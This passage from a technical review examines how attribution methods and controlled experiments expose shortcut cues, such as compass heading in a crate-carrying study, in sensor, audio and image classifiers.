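score = largest average gradient at any moment / sum of the average gradients at all moments

A high score means a single moment dominates. The spike clearly harmed the model in 24 of the 40 datasets tested. With a threshold of 0.15, the method flagged the altered class in 19 of those 24 and flagged nothing for models trained on the original data. In GunPoint, the altered class's score rose from 0.036 to 0.218. In a dataset from an accelerometer inside a robot dog walking on carpet or cement, it rose from 0.051 to 0.176.

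These are good results for a simple method, but the threshold may not work as well on new data. The highest score without a spike was 0.146, just below the threshold, and the researchers do not say that they chose the threshold using separate data. In four of the altered datasets, the class that had no spike also scored above the threshold.

The experiment was also easier than most real cases because the clean test data exposed the problem without any explanation method. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs only to speech clips labelled "happy". Performance rose from 0.761 to 0.943 on a common measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who saw only the second figure would probably take it as a good result.

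*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) comes closer to finding an unknown cue. The researchers chose five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together in clips, such as applause with laughter or a car with a man speaking. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips with the second sound and another on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse when it was missing. For running liquid with a woman speaking, average recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

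To explain a classifier, the researchers did the following:

1. Mask tenth-of-a-second segments of each clip and measure how the output changes.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what they hear.
4. Have a language model summarise the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts.
5. Keep a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it.

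The audio models received no information about which sounds might be present, but the results included "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the four shortcuts. None of these appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound. For birds with wind, the method returned only "continuous sound", so someone would have had to listen to the clips to identify the wind. Dogs with a ticking clock were a control because the classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly did not report a clock.

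The method also returned "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, which were mistakes by the audio models. However, "crowd noise" in the applause class reflected a real overlap that the researchers had not planned, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels. The list can therefore suggest cues that nobody suspected, but a person would need to check each one.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

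Attribution has also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers often call these Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag on the photograph. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps from across a dataset. Pictures whose heatmaps highlighted the tag formed their own group, so the researchers could find the pattern without checking thousands of heatmaps one by one.

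This shows that attribution can reveal an unknown cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also credits the clustering of heatmaps with finding such shortcuts without prior knowledge of them. The tag was easy to recognise once the heatmaps highlighted it, because it was legible and had nothing to do with horses. It also appeared in the pictures the researchers examined, whereas the unsuspecting examiner in the X-ray experiment saw only untagged images.

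In another well-known case, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, researchers planted the cue by choosing training pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. LIME highlighted the snow, and a viewer could see at once that it was not part of the animal.

Combining heatmaps works best when the cue stays in the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that adding up attribution over a dataset assumes this, although cues can vary from picture to picture. Activity windows have a similar problem. They can start at any point in a stride, so a cue tied to one phase of the step can fall at a different moment in each window.

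### Why a cue in a sensor channel is harder to see

A watermark covers only part of a picture, but the direction a person faces can affect every magnetometer reading in a window. In MHEALTH, a ten-second window contains 500 readings per channel. Suppose facing west raises all 500 by the same amount, and the model responds to their average. Each reading then has 1/500, or 0.2%, of the channel's total gradient. A heatmap would show an even band, and Ibarra and colleagues' score for that channel would be 0.002, far below their threshold.

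The even band suggests that the model responds to the level of the signal and not to the rhythm of the steps. But the level may depend on posture, on how the volunteer attached the sensor, or on heading, and the heatmap doesn't show which. The blurred background is probably the closest comparison among the planted image cues, since it has no distinct shape and covers a large area. The explanations were also least effective for that cue.

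A cue can also be something missing. A classifier might recognise walking without a crate by the absence of the magnetic disturbance that heavy weights cause at the wrist. Zhou and colleagues' results with absent watermarks suggest that attribution may assign too little importance to such a cue.

Even a correct score may not make anyone suspicious, especially if the sensor could plausibly measure the activity, as the magnetometers in the harvesting study could. People can recognise water in a picture or laughter in a sound clip, but they can't recognise "facing west" in a graph of magnetometer readings. They would need to compare the readings with a plan of the course or a video of the session to notice the connection. Bolaños and colleagues' method relies on models that can name a short sound, and a sensor version would need a similar way to name a direction or a loose strap.

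### How people read the scores

People experienced in machine learning may still read a ranking carelessly. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists used SHAP and a type of model that shows each feature's effect as a separate curve. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. Participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study did not involve activity data, but a developer who misunderstands a SHAP chart will have the same difficulty with sensor channels.

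Researchers still interpret activity heatmaps by checking whether they make sense. *TRACE-TS* (2026) combined Integrated Gradients and SHAP into one heatmap for a model trained on MHEALTH. For the forward-bending exercise, the chest accelerometer channels scored high from the moment their readings began to diverge. The x-axis scored highest and the y-axis lowest, which the paper describes as consistent with bending forward and limited sideways movement. That interpretation may well be right, but the heatmap could look much the same if the model responded to any forward tilt of the chest strap, including one caused by a loose fit.

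Written explanations can make the scores easier to understand, but they can also add claims that the scores do not support. Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, compared fixed templates with a large language model for turning attribution scores into text. On UCI HAR, the language model added unsupported statements based on general knowledge of sensors, and Pourghasem had to write stricter instructions to prevent this. The risk is greatest with an unsuspected cue, because general knowledge will usually suggest a plausible link between an ankle sensor and jogging even if the classifier relies on heading.

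Pourghasem then surveyed experts and non-experts, who preferred the language model's explanations to the templates and rated them clearer and more helpful. Most found a combination of text and charts the most useful. However, an explanation that people rate as clear and helpful can still describe a cue as if it were part of the movement.

A more direct test would show people explanations from two activity classifiers, only one of which relies on a planted cue, and count how many people identify that one. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test with dog breeds. A brief search found no such test for activity classifiers, with either people or language models as judges.

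## Experiments that separate the cue from the concept

A developer who suspects a particular cue does not have to wait for an explanation to reveal it. They can change the cue, leave the activity alone and see what the model does. For a feature at the top of a ranking, this takes four steps:

1. Name the cue that the feature may carry, such as compass heading.
2. Find or record data in which the cue and the intended concept come apart.
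3. Write down what the model should do if it relies on the cue, and what it should do if it relies on the concept.
4. Run the model and compare.

Researchers have to make their predictions before running the experiment, because almost any drop in accuracy can look like confirmation afterwards. A good prediction also specifies which wrong label the model will give.

### Carrying a crate in both directions

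On the Greek harvesting course, people walked out without a crate and back with one. To separate direction from load, researchers could ask each person to walk both ways with a crate and both ways without one, in random order and without reattaching the sensors. The two original combinations act as a control. If accuracy also falls on those, something other than direction has changed since the first recordings.

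The researchers would then run the existing model and count how often it labels a walking window as "with a crate", whether empty or full. These invented numbers show one possible result:

| | Walking out | Walking back |
|---|---|---|
| Without a crate | 5% | 76% |
| With a crate | 20% | 95% |

The model is right 95% of the time on the original combinations and 22% of the time on the two new ones. Turning round raises the share of "with a crate" labels by 71 points for people without a crate and 75 for people with one, an average of 73. Picking up a crate raises it by an average of 17 points. This model would use both heading and load, but mainly heading. This wouldn't show up on the original course, which covers only the top left and bottom right cells.

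Windows from the same walk resemble each other, so the researchers should compare directions within each person. If heading made no difference, each person's share would be as likely to rise as to fall when they turned around, and the chance that it would rise for all ten people would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The next step is to train a new model on the original recordings without the 15 magnetometer channels and test it on the same walks. The accuracies in this table are also invented, and guessing would give 50%:

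| Existing model, original combinations | Existing model, new combinations | Model without magnetometers, new combinations | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 88% | The existing model relied on heading, and the other channels can replace it |
| 95% | 22% | 50% | The existing model relied on heading, and the new one learned nothing that works in the other direction |
| 95% | 22% | 25% | Other channels also carry a cue tied to direction, such as the slope of the ground |
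| 95% | 93% | 92% | The existing model did not rely on heading, and the other channels can replace the magnetometers |
| 95% | 93% | 70% | The existing model did not rely on heading, but the magnetometers supplied something useful, perhaps torso tilt |
| 60% | 58% | Any | Something other than direction has changed since the first recordings |

Swapping the robot and the crates would extend the test to bending, lifting and placing, because people would then face the other way during every activity.

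Good accuracy after retraining does not show that the original model ignored the cue. The retrained model does well in both the first and fourth rows, but the original model relied on heading only in the first, perhaps because heading was the easiest pattern to learn.

In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 people lying down and stepping. An accelerometer alone can separate the two activities perfectly, so they left it out to make the task harder. A network that used only heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature still reached 99.0%. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers used the same data to choose the best network and to test it. But even a perfect score would not show what a network relies on when it also has accelerometer data, and such a network might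 depend on that data completely.

If the crate test shows that the model relies on heading, the researchers can retrain it on equal numbers of examples from all four combinations. Heading then no longer predicts whether someone is carrying a crate, and the model can still use the magnetometers to measure tilt.

### Reversing the compass in software

Researchers could try a cheaper test before going back to the farm. Someone who makes the same movement facing the other way produces the same accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and only the magnetometer readings change. Let m be a magnetometer reading and u an arrow of length 1 that points straight up, both expressed along the sensor's own axes. After a half turn, the reading becomes

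m′ = 2(m · u)u − m

where m · u is the strength of the field along the vertical. The formula keeps the vertical part of the field and reverses the horizontal part.

In central Greece, the readings for an upright person facing north are about (26, 0, −38) µT on the forward, right and upward axes. Here u is (0, 0, 1), so m · u is −38 and m′ is (−26, 0, −38), the reading for someone facing south. If the person bends forward by 90 degrees, the original reading is (38, 0, 26) and the transformed reading is (38, 0, −26). The forward value is 38 in both, so it still distinguishes bending forward from bending backward.

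The half turn is a more specific test than shuffling or blanking the magnetometer, which would remove both heading and tilt. If it changes many "with a crate" labels to "without a crate", the model relies on heading.

The calculation assumes the researchers can work out which way is up, which is harder while someone is lifting a crate because the accelerometer also registers the movement. It also assumes the magnetic field is the same along the course. A metal robot would distort the field, and the researchers first need to subtract any magnetism in the sensor itself. If the classifier uses computed features, they have to reverse the raw readings and compute the features again.

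### Rotating a whole sensor

Developers more often rotate all the readings from a device together, to imitate a wearer who attached it at a different angle. For a rotation by an angle θ about the x-axis, the new readings are

x′ = x

y′ = y cos θ − z sin θ

z′ = y sin θ + z cos θ

*On Neural Inertial Classification Networks for Pedestrian Activity Recognition* (2025) uses rotations of 30 degrees about each axis for both the accelerometer and the gyroscope. The sensors in a device turn together, so they all need the same rotation.

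In the data for *Robust In-the-Wild Exercise Recognition from a Single Wearable* (2025), two participants wore the left sensor upside down. The researchers simulated this with a 180-degree rotation about the x-axis, which reverses the signs of y and z.

Reordering a sensor's axes can produce a mirror image instead of a rotation. *Detecting Informative Channels* (2025) describes the six possible orders of x, y and z as rotations, but three of them, (x, z, y), (z, y, x) and (y, x, z), are mirror images because they exchange two axes and leave the third in place. Turning a watch cannot produce these three, so a model may fail on them only because the input is unfamiliar, as with blanking. The six orders also leave out the upside-down watch, which requires sign changes.

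Rotated copies can also go into the training data. Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using 700,000 Person-days of Wearable Data*, added random axis swaps and rotations because manufacturers orient the axes differently. They trained a network on unlabelled recordings from about 100,000 people, then adapted it to seven smaller labelled datasets and tested it on new people. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 2.5% to 100% higher than that of the same network trained from scratch, with a median improvement of 18.4%. These gains reflect the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the rotations contributed.

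A network can also be built to be rotation-invariant, so that its output stays the same when the sensor turns. *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts* (2026) tested such a network on four datasets with several sensors per person, applying a different fixed rotation at each place on the body. The network kept its macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over activities, and did better than networks trained on rotated copies of the data.

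All these methods assume that the sensor's orientation is not part of the activity. That assumption is wrong for lying and standing in UCI HAR, where a model that ignored every rotation could not use gravity to tell the two postures apart. Rotations of 10 or 20 degrees would be a better test for these postures, because they imitate a loose belt without making standing look like lying.

Rotating the whole device does not remove compass heading from the data, because the accelerometer and magnetometer readings turn together and the angle between the forward push of each step and the earth's magnetic field stays the same. A model could pass a rotation test and still recognise the direction of travel.

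### New people, positions and datasets

Researchers can also look for unknown cues by testing the model on data from new sources. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) describes tests on new users, devices and datasets, among others. Such a test can expose a cue only if the cue differs between the training data and the new data.

In *HARENA*, macro-F1 fell by a median of 15.0 points on new people with three-second windows. That is about three times the typical spread between network designs on the same dataset, so changing the design would usually recover only part of the loss.

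Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking*, compared a standard network with one designed to ignore differences between people, positions or datasets. The average accuracies were:

| New in the test | Standard training | Two-branch network |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Position of the sensor on the body | 30.6% | 39.1% |
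| Dataset | 33.3% | 53.1% |

The test on new datasets used only the six activities shared by all four datasets, and an accuracy of 53.1% still meant nearly half the windows were mislabeled. The position test was harder in one way, because it had 19 activities and the network might learn from the arms, torso and one leg before being tested on the other leg.

During training, one branch of the network learns to predict the activity and the other learns to predict which group, such as a group of people, a window came from. A penalty pushes the two branches to learn statistically independent features. The researchers then remove the second branch. They call the first branch's features causal, but the penalty acts only on differences between groups. If every group walked the same course in the same direction, heading would give no information about the group, and the penalty would not stop the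 network from using it.

For example, in their test on new people in the DSADS dataset, confusions between standing and standing still in an elevator fell from 53 windows to 5. The network may have become better at recognising the elevator's small movements. But an elevator's steel walls can affect the magnetometer readings, so the network may have learned to recognise that effect instead. If all the volunteers used the same elevator, testing on new volunteers could not separate these explanations, but testing in a second elevator or in an ordinary room with steel walls could.

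The type of model may also affect how well it performs in new conditions. *Sensors for Human Activity Recognition* (Liu, Gamboa and Schultz, 2023) summarises a comparison by Bento and colleagues in which neural networks at first did better than models using hand-designed features, but the order reversed as the test data became less like the training data.

When accuracy falls on a new dataset, the cause is unclear because the people, devices, attachment and instructions may all have changed. To find out which one matters, researchers need to change them one at a time, as in the crate experiment.

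### Swapping the background

In video, researchers can cut the person out of each frame and place them in front of a different background. If the model labels a swimmer in a dance studio "dancing", it probably relies on the setting. The test is valid only if cutting and pasting leaves no traces that affect the model, such as hard edges or the wrong lighting. Researchers can check this by also pasting the swimmer in front of another pool. If the model fails there too, the pasting itself may be the problem.

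The swap also assumes that the background is not part of the concept. Water is arguably part of swimming, so a person making the same arm movements on a studio floor may not be swimming. A clip of someone dancing beside a pool avoids this problem because the person is clearly still dancing.

Waterbirds, a dataset of still images, applies the same idea to birds. In the training set, 95% of water birds appear against water and 95% of land birds against land. The test set contains all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues report that the network ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 82.7%, but only 67.9% on its worst combination. AlexNet, an older network, averaged 66.8%, with 20.2% on its worst combination.

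With two possible labels, 20.2% is far worse than guessing. The background probably outweighed the bird in many of these pictures, but a general tendency to choose one of the two labels could also have contributed. Comparing all four cells, as with the crate, would separate these two effects.

### Muting internal units tied to a known cue

Ahsan and colleagues presented their paper at the ESANN conference in April 2026. Its main subject is a way to remove a known cue from a trained network without retraining it. Single units in a network often respond to several things at once, such as a bird and the water behind it, so turning one off can remove both. The researchers therefore added a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-describes the activity of the first in a larger set of units, only a few of which respond strongly at a time. Training it minimises

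average reconstruction error + λ × average total size of the unit responses

where λ sets how strongly the training favours few active units. They then did the following:

1. Mark which pictures in a small labelled set contain the cue.
2. Compute the correlation between each unit's response and the presence of the cue.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Convert the result back and pass it to the original network's final layer.

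They tested this on Waterbirds and on pictures of skin tumours from the ISIC collection. Half of the benign tumours in ISIC appear with coloured bandages, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones, so the hardest group is malignant tumours with bandages. With 25 labelled pictures for each combination, the accuracies on the worst group were:

| Pictures and network | Original | After muting | Better of two rival methods |
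|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 27.7% |
| Tumours, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The improvement on tumours with ResNet50 was large, and average accuracy also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%. Muting was less successful with AlexNet on birds, where it still did worse than guessing on the worst group. The two competing methods also improved with more labels, and with 200 pictures per combination, both beat muting on tumours with AlexNet.

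Muting provides evidence that changing the input can't, because it acts on the network's own representation of the cue. If muting those units fixes the errors, the network was probably using them. But the paper does not report results for muting a random 1% of the units, or for passing the signal through the autoencoder without muting any. Those controls matter because accuracy stayed high even when the researchers muted up to about 70% of the units.

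The experiment used only still images. To try it on the harvesting model, researchers would need to replace the original tree ensemble with a neural network and collect labelled windows from all four combinations of heading and load. They would need all four because, on the original course, a unit that responds to the crate would correlate with heading just as well as one that responds to the compass. Muting the units most correlated with heading could then remove the concept along with the cue.

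### Components with names

Kuschel and colleagues explain a model by splitting each signal into components that have a meaning to people. For heart rate, these are the average level and the variation from beat to beat. For skin temperature, they are the average level, the rises and the falls. The components can be put back together into the original signal, so the researchers can weaken one, rebuild the signal and run the existing model on it.

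Each component gets a weight wᵢ between 0 (replaced by a baseline from the training data) and 1 (left as it was). The software looks for the weights that minimise

average of the wᵢ + 25 × max(0, change in output − 0.01)

The first term favours removing components, and the second penalises any change in the output beyond 0.01. A change of 0.05 adds a penalty of 25 × 0.04 = 1, the same as keeping every component at full weight. The remaining components are the ones the model's output depends on for that window.

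The researchers applied this to a network that detects epileptic seizures from a wristband, using data from 37 patients and 61 seizures. The network was 87.8% accurate on a balanced set of windows. Unusual movements and average heart rate had the highest scores, as expected for seizures that involve shaking. Average skin temperature scored 0.127, almost as much as the average level of acceleration at 0.135. The researchers knew of no established link between skin temperature and seizures.

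The researchers suspect a confounder, something else that differs between the seizure and seizure-free windows. They paired these windows at random within each patient, and hospital blankets may have covered some of the wrists. They could test this by using ward video to pair each seizure with a seizure-free window in which the same patient's wrist was equally covered. If the temperature score then fell to zero, blankets would be a likely explanation.

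The temperature component raised suspicion only because the researchers had included it without expecting it to matter. They warn that choosing only components expected to matter leads to circular reasoning, and they recommend adding some that seem irrelevant.

A component's name can also suggest more than the component measures. Kuschel and colleagues' "gravitational component" can't distinguish lying from standing, although its name suggests a measure of posture. The component is an average level of acceleration, but they combine the three axes into a total, √(x² + y² + z²), before averaging, and that total is 1 g for a still sensor at any angle.

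### Concepts that the model has to use

*X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) builds concepts into the model itself, whereas the components in Kuschel and colleagues' method describe a model that already exists. The first part of the X-CHAR network turns sensor signals into scores for simple activities, such as washing hands. The second part uses only those scores to recognise a longer activity, such as using a restroom hygienically. The explanation consists of the sequence of simple activities and the most similar training sequence with a different label.

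People labelling the data only have to list the simple activities in order, without giving start and end times. Training adds up the probabilities of all the timings that fit the list:

probability of the list = sum over fitting timings of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the network gives to the activity, or to "none", at each moment in that timing. If the list is "flush, wash" and there are three moments, five timings fit: flush-flush-wash, flush-wash-wash, flush-none-wash, flush-wash-none and none-flush-wash.

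The researchers tested the model on three datasets:

| Dataset | F1 for the long activity | Accuracy for the simple activities |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing tasks, from an accelerometer | 0.970 | 89% |
| Opportunity (household tasks), from motion sensors | 0.836 | 67% |
| Restaurant tasks, from sound | 0.988 | 97% |

The results were similar to or better than those of networks without the concept layer, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy much. However, the Opportunity test used only one new person. The researchers also made the nursing activities by joining randomly chosen recordings of simple tasks. This helps separate a long activity from the place where it happened, but real nurses move between tasks in ways that joined recordings don't show.

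X-CHAR makes some mistakes easier to find. If the model detects hand washing and a video shows that there was none, the error is in the first part of the network. A ranking of channels could not show this. But X-CHAR does not score how important each concept was. The second part of the network also receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences in them could pass on information that none of the concept names describe.

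A concept's name can also hide a cue, because the name comes from the training label rather than from what the network detects. Suppose everyone in the training data washed their hands at the same sink, facing east. A network with magnetometer inputs, like the one for Opportunity, could learn to output "wash hands" whenever someone faces east and moves their arms. The explanation "flush, wash hands" would look reasonable and would correctly describe what the second part of the network used.

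Jeyakumar and colleagues' checks would not detect this. When they shuffled parts of the signal and added noise, the explanations changed along with the predictions. They also asked 75 people to choose between pairs of explanations. Participants preferred X-CHAR's explanations to those from methods that use the raw signal in 72% to 88% of comparisons. However, they would probably have liked an explanation that used "wash hands" just as much if the network had learned to recognise the sink instead.

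Researchers could also use the crate design here, by recording people washing their hands at sinks that face different ways and people drying dishes at the original sink. If the "wash hands" score stays high for drying dishes but drops for handwashing at the new sinks, the network has learned to recognize the original sink rather than handwashing.
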